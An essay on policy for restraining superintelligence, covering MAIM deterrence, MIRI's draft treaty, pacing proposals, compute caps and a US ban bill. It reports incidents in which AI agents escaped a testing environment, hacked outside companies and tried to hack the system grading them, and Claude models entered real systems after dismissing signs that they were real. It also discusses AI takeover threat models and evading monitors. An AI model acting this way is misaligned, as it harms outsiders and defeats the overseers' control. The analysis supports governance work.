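In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, proposed a way to restrain superintelligence, which could begin without a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each great power would expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence alone, so none would try. A rival has reason to sabotage a project even if it doubts that the project will succeed, because an AI that escaped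 control could destroy the rival too.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain what would keep deterrence stable. Governments would agree on escalating responses, from secret interference with a training run to open cyberattacks and finally missile strikes, to give a rival chances to back down. They would discuss what would provoke an attack, above all a huge fleet of AI systems doing AI research without people. They would also avoid burying or fortifying data centers in ways that suggested they were preparing to seek dominance. Over time, inspections would give them better information than spying does.

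The comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading in one important way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the logic of a nuclear first strike. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and *I* the cost of attacking. The strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

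Suppose *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. If an attack has a 90% chance of success (π = 0.9), victory has to be worth about 12 to justify it. If the chance is 10%, victory has to be worth 910. Submarines that survive a first strike make π small, so both sides can wait. In a race for superintelligence, the loser may have no way to retaliate. A state that fears losing would then have to act before its rival finishes, when it cannot be sure how close the rival is.

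Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on attacking first, and compare it with attacks on Iran's nuclear program. Attacking first requires early detection. David Abecassis, who also worked on the draft treaty, argues in the critique MIRI published that nobody could monitor the proposed red line well enough. He says AI takes over research gradually, so a rival may never clearly cross the line on a particular day, and the final steps might happen too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts allow months or years. They add that vague threats can also deter, since nobody has tested exactly how large a cyberattack would provoke an American nuclear response.

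Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would achieve enough. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, add that stopping voluntarily leaves a country about as badly off as being sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would still help by slowing the race and forcing a determined country to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, which would reveal its intentions.

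Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates how likely the mechanism is to work when the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60% chance that it would then use attacks to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are rough, and he notes that the last two affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. But even an 80% chance for each step would give only about 51%.

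Better cyber defenses could make matters worse, because if data centers became immune to cyberattack, countries could threaten them only with missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers that situation dangerously unstable. Other researchers prefer to make attacks less tempting. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient, as it did its nuclear forces in the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would add mutual restraint and assurances.

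MAIM and the MIRI draft treaty both rely on the threat of attack, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will eventually lead to enforceable agreements. The treaty draws its line at unregistered chips and large training runs, which inspectors can detect long before AI can build its successor. If either plan is likely to involve sabotage, the treaty's earlier and more visible line is safer.

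### Secret projects and defection

Going by the draft's figures, a government could break the cap in secret. Inspectors can probably find a cluster of 10,000 H100s, but Scher and colleagues are unsure whether they could find one of 1,000. The smaller cluster would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days and 10²⁵ in about four months. That is still far from superintelligence, which nobody has built even with much larger clusters. But if a secret laboratory improved its algorithms sixfold a year, after two years its 1,000 chips would match 36,000 running the original algorithms. The ban on research and the protection of whistleblowers therefore matter more against secret projects than trying to find every chip.

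A country willing to expel the inspectors could also break the treaty openly, without waiting out the year's notice. A registered data center with 100,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and 10²⁶ in 12 days. Other countries would have far less time to respond than after the seizure of an atomic plant. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying existing chips would be safer, because rebuilding the industry might take a decade or more, but they keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI. As a compromise, they mention switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's data centers, or chips that need regular permission from several countries to keep working.

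Whether a government would want to cheat depends largely on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) studies when a moratorium would be in the interest of two rival states, but a simpler calculation shows the main point. Suppose one country has stopped and the other can race, which would end in either victory for it or catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, racing is a bad bet when the catastrophe is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as victory is good. That threshold is 99 times at a 1% chance of catastrophe, nine times at 10%, and one ninth at MIRI's 90%.

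Scher and colleagues may be right that a 10% risk of extinction is enough to make stopping attractive, because a selfish leader might well think extinction more than nine times as bad as victory is good. But the calculation assumes that the rival has stopped too. If the rival is racing in secret, a country that stops gives up its chance of winning and may still suffer the catastrophe. Governments therefore have to agree about the danger and be able to check on one another.

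Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Their plan builds up to one, starting with joint declarations, hotlines and advance notice of large training runs. MIRI argues in its summary that a frightening accident or a surge of public support could change minds quickly. This is plausible, but a crisis is a bad time to invent an inspection system, so even governments merely curious about a halt have reason to start developing one now.

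### The risk of war

The treaty's most alarming feature is that it would make war over AI lawful among its members in some circumstances. Scher and colleagues reply that governments fearing for their survival would attack anyway, and that written rules would make attacks rarer and more limited. The threat of attack might also deter a ruler who thought superintelligence would make him powerful and did not believe it was dangerous.

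Their examples show the limits of this reply. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, when Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Bombing a Chinese or American data center could start a nuclear war, whatever the two countries had promised. The leading members would have to enforce the treaty against each other mostly through sanctions, sabotage and the threat of ending it. Force would be a realistic option mainly against weaker countries.

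*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. A treaty that kept the chip trade open to all its members might reduce that danger, but it would increase the danger if China or the United States came to believe that the other was cheating and that inspections could not settle the matter.

### What the world would give up

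A halt would deny people the benefits that better general-purpose AI might bring, including medical discoveries. It would also hurt investors and end the American lead. Scher and colleagues list most of these drawbacks but think the treaty's benefits outweigh them.

The comparison depends on how much a halt would reduce the risk of extinction. If, for illustration, better AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, about one in six of the current total, a 20-year halt would result in 200 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, a halt that lowered the risk of extinction by 2.5 percentage points would save the same number on average. A larger reduction would make the halt worthwhile even if we gave no weight to future generations, but a halt that only delayed the danger would save far fewer people.

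What people do during the halt matters as much as its length. If governments stopped AI development but neglected alignment research, they would face the same danger twenty years later, even if they had become better at policing chips. The draft encourages alignment research but requires no country to fund it. A treaty this restrictive should also commit its members to funding the research that would let them lift the ban.

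### Two governments over everyone else

Under the draft, a university in Brazil that wanted to train AI on 16 chips for more than about a week would need written permission from an American inspector and a Chinese one. Brazil could recommend amendments to the treaty but could vote on them only if the two founders gave it a seat on the council. The technical body might install hardware that let the council switch off chips in any registered data center. Each of the two founders could also veto some exceptions to the training limits.

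Two governments that agreed with each other could abuse this system. They could exempt their own companies while keeping everyone else below the cap, and eventually build superintelligence together. Either could use information about other countries' data centers for spying. If one of them attacked a smaller country without good reason, the council would review the attack, but the attacker could block a finding against it with its own vote. At home, a government could use its list of AI researchers to harass critics.

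Scher and colleagues answer the charge that such a treaty would encourage authoritarian rule by arguing that the present course is much worse, since a company that built an obedient superintelligence today might leave one to ten people in control of it. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear plants, restrict exports and carry out extensive surveillance. As safeguards, they suggest narrow powers, openness and shared control.

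The first reply is strong as long as the halt holds. Inspectors who control chips have much less power than the owner of a superintelligence, and the council, unlike the members of a joint project, would have no such system to seize. But the reply doesn't justify the council's rules, which could be fairer without weakening the ban. The treaty could allow higher training limits or major exceptions only if a large majority of all members approved. It could also let any member start an inspection unless most of the others objected, and bar a country from judging its own attack. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could insist on some of these changes, since inspectors need their cooperation to track new chips.

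Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could act quickly when technology changed. As a compromise, the technical body could tighten the limits at short notice, as the draft allows, but loosening them would be slow and open to objection from many countries. Tightening the limits by mistake would delay useful AI by a few months, whereas it might be impossible to correct the mistake of loosening them.

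## Slowing the frontier: the pacing proposals

Pacing means deliberately slowing how quickly frontier models become more capable, without stopping development. It would require far less of governments than MIRI's treaty. By the end of 2026, the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed some version of it, though they disagree about how much to slow down and what to measure. Their companies are already ahead in the race that any rules they help write would govern.

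### The open letter

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On July 28, employees of several competing companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The next day, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives.

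The statement's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They wrote that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the technical means or the institutions to coordinate a slowdown.

The signatories were unusually senior and included Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints an early count of 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. Going by LinkedIn's staff numbers, that was about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

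Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording was too soft. He argued that if some engineers put a bridge's chance of collapsing at 2–20% and others put it at 90%, officials would close it at once, and nobody would begin a statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. He has a point about the tone, but the request makes sense whichever estimate is right, because governments cannot slow AI in an emergency unless they have already developed the tools to do so.

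### What changed Amodei's mind

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the first of two essays on the subject, gives this incident as one of two reasons to slow down.

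The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He adds that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. The company's September assessment covered four cases in which Claude models entered real systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The cases show that a model can pursue its task recklessly enough to harm outsiders, but they are weak evidence about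 whether AI could break out of a well-run laboratory, because human error gave the models the opportunity.

Amodei's other reason is the speed of AI progress, which he believes increased drastically in about the summer of 2026, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which supports a more modest version of his claim.

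Amodei saw little sense in a pause when an earlier open letter called for one in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so he thinks studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, which gives researchers something to study. He thinks an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong.

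### From three steps to a law

The September essay proposes three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. They would check safety practices, report incidents and examine both the finished products and how the company trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

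Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's reply that OpenAI would do the same. Agreeing on speed is legally harder because competitors who jointly hold back their products can look like a cartel, so Amodei wants the government's help in reaching an agreement.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, turned these ideas into an outline for legislation with five principles:

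1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and they publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, test the models.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" prevents a much more capable new model from contributing to AI research for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.
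5. The government paces the frontier by blocking models that reach certain levels of capability before safety and security have improved enough to match.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two further conditions. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that obeyed the federal law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

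The evaluators matter most, because without them outsiders could not tell whether a company was keeping its commitments. In its study of Anthropic, METR had the right to publish its main conclusions about risk despite the company's redactions, and to disclose whether those conclusions depended on redacted evidence. Evaluators with those rights can warn the public even when they cannot show all their evidence.

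### What a waiting period buys

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the speed limit as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future ones. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks.

The wait is meant to break the tightest form of the loop, in which each new model immediately starts improving the next. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks even 14 days would be enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes only six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the capabilities he fears. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter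 because Anthropic would continue its research with the previous model during each wait.

A forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios and policy plans for advanced AI, gives similarly small numbers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports its median estimates. If every company had to wait 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later and would be able to do nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. A 14-day wait would delay these milestones by two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week postponement of pretraining would add only two or three days of delay, since research would continue.

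Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid the wait by releasing many minor updates. A law would also have to cover customers, because a rival could otherwise buy access to the new model and use it for research while the developer waited.

In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had suggested a much longer wait. Companies could use an AI for AI research only once perhaps nine months had passed since it finished training. In January 2027, for example, a company's researchers could use only AI that had finished training by April 2026. The company could still build and sell better models, but those models would start speeding up work on their successors much later.

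### A cap on capabilities research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026), also of the AI Futures Project, propose limiting the computing power used to make AI more capable. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, including who ran it and for how long. It would convert the hours into a common unit, since chips differ in power, and classify each job by whether it helped improve capabilities. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

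Larsen and Dean give an example of a company's compute before and after such a shift:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking customers' requests for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The columns add up to slightly less than 100% because of rounding. Larsen and Dean put the total for capabilities after the shift at 20%, which allows for the small part of customers' use that the company feeds back into training.

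Their proposed cap is even lower, at 15%. A company that now devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities would have to cut that compute to less than a quarter of its current level (15/64 ≈ 0.23). Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

A simple calculation shows why the delay might be about that long. If a company's total compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, its capabilities research returns to its old size after

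ln(64/15) / ln(*g*) years.

That is just over a year if compute quadruples annually and 16 months if it triples. The calculation leaves out many factors. Researchers would save their remaining compute for the most promising experiments, which would shorten the delay, but they would have less AI labor to help them.

A cap on the share of compute loosens whenever a company buys more chips. A fixed limit on training compute, such as the one in MIRI's treaty, weakens as algorithms improve. A cap on research slows the improvement of algorithms too, but it still permits more research each year. Larsen and Dean accept that a year's delay would most likely not prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

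The cap would appeal to companies because they could keep using all their chips. In the example, the share of compute available to paying customers rises from 19% to 51%, so a company might earn more while it slowed down. This flexibility is also a danger, because a company that abandoned the cap could move its chips back to capabilities research almost at once.

The cap also depends on separating safety research from capabilities research, which is hard because research on how models learn can advance both. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities toward the cap, and they admit that there are many edge cases. The August proposal avoided some of this difficulty by requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research. A company would then have little reason to hide valuable capabilities work under the safety label, because its rivals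 could read about it. That proposal would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety work, leaving 5% for everything else.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute, how much of their AI research AI does and how well people oversee AI agents. The paper starts this disclosure with a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures, and the company plans to let several outside organizations check such numbers.

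### What to measure

OpenAI prefers to limit how capable AI becomes. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people, and loosen them as safety methods improve and people become more capable. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

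Pachocki had suggested a measure a week earlier. During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token. If it assigns probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next in the *i*th of *N* places, its loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

and its perplexity is *e*^*L*. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower loss and lower perplexity. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain level until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

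Kaplan answered on December 4 that loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. Loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

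| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A minimum loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could have infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it never produced the letter Z, yet still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

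Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behavior. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, adds that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Limits on training compute look no better in light of Kaplan's essay. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and outsiders usually overestimated the amount. Forethought's joint project would require permission only for training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, so it would not have restricted these models. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP might have restricted them, but inspectors could not have relied on public estimates to enforce it.

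Kaplan would track the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and have embedded evaluators verify the results. These measures are closer to the dangers than loss is. However, a developer learns how capable a model is only after building it, and by then a thief could steal it or an insider could misuse it. Loss is easier to forecast before training begins.

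The measures can also differ on whether AI progress is speeding up. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times as fast in 2026 as between 2022 and 2025, with no comparable acceleration in measured capabilities. Researchers do not yet agree on why. A regulator would benefit from using both kinds of measure, and Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss as one part of a larger system. They warn that companies would keep discovering better methods they could not yet use, and that progress could jump if the limit ended or someone stole those methods.

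There is a similar disagreement over Amodei's fifth principle, which would have officials judge whether safety had kept up with capabilities. In August, Lifland and colleagues thought a limit on risk would be ideal if regulators could run it well, and gave the example of a maximum 1% existential risk per month. That limit would allow a risk of 11% over a year (1 − 0.99¹²) and 45% over five years. A tolerable limit would have to be far lower, and nobody can measure the risk that precisely. By December, Lifland preferred caps on compute for now.

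### China and Plan A

The usual objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. In his November essay Amodei replied that the American lead was large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States could restrain China in other ways, chiefly by controlling exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less to copy. Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American ones, a method known as distillation, and may steal American algorithms.

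How much an American slowdown would help depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying American companies. Suppose those companies are seven months ahead, which is about how far the best open-weight model lags on cybersecurity tests, and they slow to half their present pace. A Chinese rival that kept going at full speed would catch up in 14 months. If half of the rival's progress came from copying the Americans, it would slow to three quarters of its old pace and need 28 months.

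Amodei and Lifland disagree less about China than about how hard alignment is. If Amodei is right that a year or two of extra time would be enough, the United States might be able to get it without China's agreement. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, more than any American lead could provide.

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the AI Futures Project's plan for slowing AI internationally. In the original version, published shortly before the August proposals, countries first agree to pace AI, and serious domestic regulation follows. By August, its authors thought it might be better to start with American rules and extend them to other countries. Either approach could use the same tools. For example, the United States and China could each cap capabilities research or require companies to wait before using new models for AI research.

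In December, Lifland said he now favors the United States pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The result might be Plan A or MIRI's treaty, which he calls Plan S. The United States would turn to Plan B only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. It would then resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

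Plan A would be harder to verify than a halt. Inspectors under MIRI's proposal would mostly look for unregistered chips and large training runs, but under a deal that let research continue, they would have to find out what each data center was working on. American companies are only beginning to admit evaluators from their own country, and neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other's inspectors the same access soon. Dean Ball, who signed the July letter, has suggested starting with just those two countries, which would at least keep the number of inspectors small.

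Pausing first is also risky. On the figures above, if the United States stopped completely, China would catch up in seven months, or in 14 if half its progress depended on American advances. American negotiators would have about that long before their own government felt pressure to resume.

### Slowing down or stopping

Häggström thinks even a serious slowdown would not be enough. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver should stop. After Amodei's first essay, he took the proposal to mean slowing to about 50. After the second, he thought 85 was a better description.

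Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits will be great, and that it can be built safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Such promises would be worth more if the companies announced in advance what evidence would make them stop.

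Slowing AI development makes sense if researchers can spot dangers in time to avoid them, and Amodei roughly believes they can. In his view, each generation of models shows researchers more about what can go wrong, and companies can respond before the next one arrives. The break-ins of 2026 partly support him, since they exposed a dangerous tendency while the damage was still small. But OpenAI did not foresee that its agents would attack other companies, and a more capable group of agents might do serious harm before any minor incident reveals the danger.

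OpenAI showed in September that a company can pause temporarily. After an agent escaped from a training environment, the company suspended work on its strongest models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". Pausing is a sensible way for one company to respond to an accident, but a general pause would need a way to make every company comply and some idea of what researchers would have to achieve before it ended.

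### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Critics suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful and invites rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. In *The Politics of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, James O'Sullivan argues more broadly that treating superintelligence as inevitable lets a few technologists make decisions about everyone's future and distracts from the harm AI already does.

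Some evidence supports the suspicion. CBS News recalls that Elon Musk, the most prominent signatory of the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, was quietly founding an AI company at the time. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign a statement defending open-weight models shortly before the employees' letter appeared. Amodei denied that the company had ever sought to ban such models, but he called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. A crackdown would protect American security if he is right about the danger, but it would also protect Anthropic, because distillation is one of the cheapest ways to catch up with the company.

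Investors did not seem worried by Amodei's plan. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei published it. One morning's share price is weak evidence, and it doesn't show that he was insincere, but it fits Lifland's estimate that Anthropic's pledges would delay the company very little.

Self-interest cannot explain all the warnings. Some of the most alarming come from people and groups with nothing to gain from the companies' success, including MIRI, whose treaty would forbid the companies' most ambitious work. Amodei's plan would also keep Anthropic liable for its mistakes, expose it to stricter state laws and let officials stop its training runs, none of which a company would normally seek. And the break-ins were real, whatever the companies hoped to gain by talking about them.

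A person can sincerely fear the race and still take part in it. Max Tegmark, whose organization published the 2023 letter, told CBS News that he sympathizes with the chief executives because they feel an irresistible pressure not to let anyone overtake them. He therefore wants the US government to step in.

O'Sullivan's objection about who decides is harder to answer. A person can accept every warning in Amodei's essays and still ask why the heads of two companies should propose the speed limit and choose how to measure it. Amodei agrees that society must have a say. Suspicion of self-interest is most useful when applied to each rule separately, because even a sincere executive may prefer rules that suit his company.

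### Who gains from a slower race

Pacing would make any one company less likely to overpower its rivals or its government. In the earlier example, a three-month lead gave a 1.6-fold advantage at the recent pace of algorithmic progress and an 88-fold advantage at ten times that pace. Moving compute from capabilities research to customers would also help. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company starts with more than three times as much compute for capabilities research as for all its customers. After the change, customers have more than two and a half times as much as the researchers.

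Of the two main ways of slowing research, a waiting period that applies only to frontier models would hold back the leader while others catch up, whereas a cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research would preserve the companies' ranking. If one company has ten million chips and another has one million, a 15% cap leaves them with 1.5 million and 150,000 for this research, so the larger company keeps its tenfold advantage. Legislators could correct this by setting a lower percentage for the companies with the most chips and exempting those far behind the frontier. Audits and risk assessments also cost a small company proportionally more, so requirements should depend on how capable its models are.

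Even then, the leading companies might do well as a group. They would sell more of their computing power, face less pressure to outspend one another and have more time to build relationships with their regulators. Export controls and limits on distillation would keep out some foreign competitors. OpenAI says that competition helps prevent concentrated power, but an agreement among a few companies to slow down could weaken that competition unless the authorities monitored the agreement closely.

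The government would gain power too. Hegseth could only try to cut Anthropic off from customers, whereas an official with the authority Amodei proposes could stop it from training or using a model. A president might use that authority to punish a company that refused to help him, or approve a loyal company's models and delay its rival's. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that a system based on judgments of risk would be especially vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. A published cap on compute leaves officials less room for favoritism, which is a good reason to prefer it even if it measures danger less directly. Companies should also be able to challenge an order in court, and the evaluators should report to legislators from more than one party as well as to the agency that issues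 the orders.

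## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. The bill would ban superintelligence in the United States, pause work on the most advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to license AI work after the pause. Amodei's outline would let companies keep building more capable models under supervision, whereas this bill sets a capability level that no company could legally reach.

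The sponsors explained their reasons three weeks earlier in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. They fear that companies are losing control of their AI, and cite the July break-ins by OpenAI's agents, which the company took nearly two weeks to discover. Sanders also objects to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". The sponsors also say that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop or delay development if their AI outpaced their safeguards, but had done little to back those promises up.

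### Two definitions and a list of warning signs

Under the Act, a system would count as superintelligence if it met either of two definitions, one of which concerns general ability. In their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar covered AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The text they introduced seems narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the text covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

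Neither phrase specifies which people the AI is compared with. Suppose a model does better than a typical adult in 80 fields out of 100, but better than the leading experts in only 30. It beats people in most fields only if the comparison is with typical adults. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond the best humans, so a regulator who chose the typical adult as the standard would be banning much weaker AI.

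The other definition covers AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It resembles the one in MIRI's draft treaty, but would also cover a system that could take control without killing anyone. The bill also bans systems that show warning signs of superintelligence.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's restrictions on systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits. It would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, and would prohibit companies from using such a system internally.

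### Would the bill outlaw today's AI?

Reason argues that it would. Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Anthropic's latest model, is a good test. The table covers both definitions and five of the warning signs.

| What the bill covers | Does Claude Mythos 5.2 qualify? |
|---|---|
| Beats human performance in most domains or tasks | Arguable, depending on which people and tasks the regulator chooses |
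| Can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment | No evidence that it can |
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Probably, given the speedup that METR found at Anthropic |
| Can get around restrictions to hack into computers | Yes, since even the first Mythos could exploit unknown flaws |
| Can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Possibly, since Anthropic sells the same model to the public only with strong biology safeguards |
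| Can deceive people | Yes, if writing a convincing lie is enough |
| Can modify its own functions | Unclear, since it can write code for training AI but cannot change its own weights unless someone gives it access |

Mythos would probably fall outside both definitions of superintelligence, but its hacking ability alone would make it illegal. Reason also notes that the sponsors said in September that existing models could hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI.

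The research clause is more debatable than Reason suggests. Reason says that even if doubling the pace of improvement does not count as "greatly" accelerating research, no adverb limits the word "automate". But automating the process of AI research could mean doing all of it, and Epoch AI's experiment suggests that models still struggle to invent new methods. A court might therefore acquit a developer under that clause. It would be much harder to defend a model under the deception clause, because a model that can play poker or write a crime novel can deceive people.

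The ban on possession could reach far beyond AI laboratories. A hospital that downloaded a capable open-weight model to search its own network for security flaws would possess a system that can hack. The criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations, and recklessness in American law usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. An engineer who had read METR's report would find it hard to deny knowing that Claude might be speeding up AI research.

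Casar's public remarks only partly answer this criticism. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he said the bill would not pause all AI and that he hopes for medical breakthroughs from the technology. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, he described superintelligence as AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off, which is narrower than the list of traits. The summary also has the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so developers might be able to fix a model before anyone prosecuted them.

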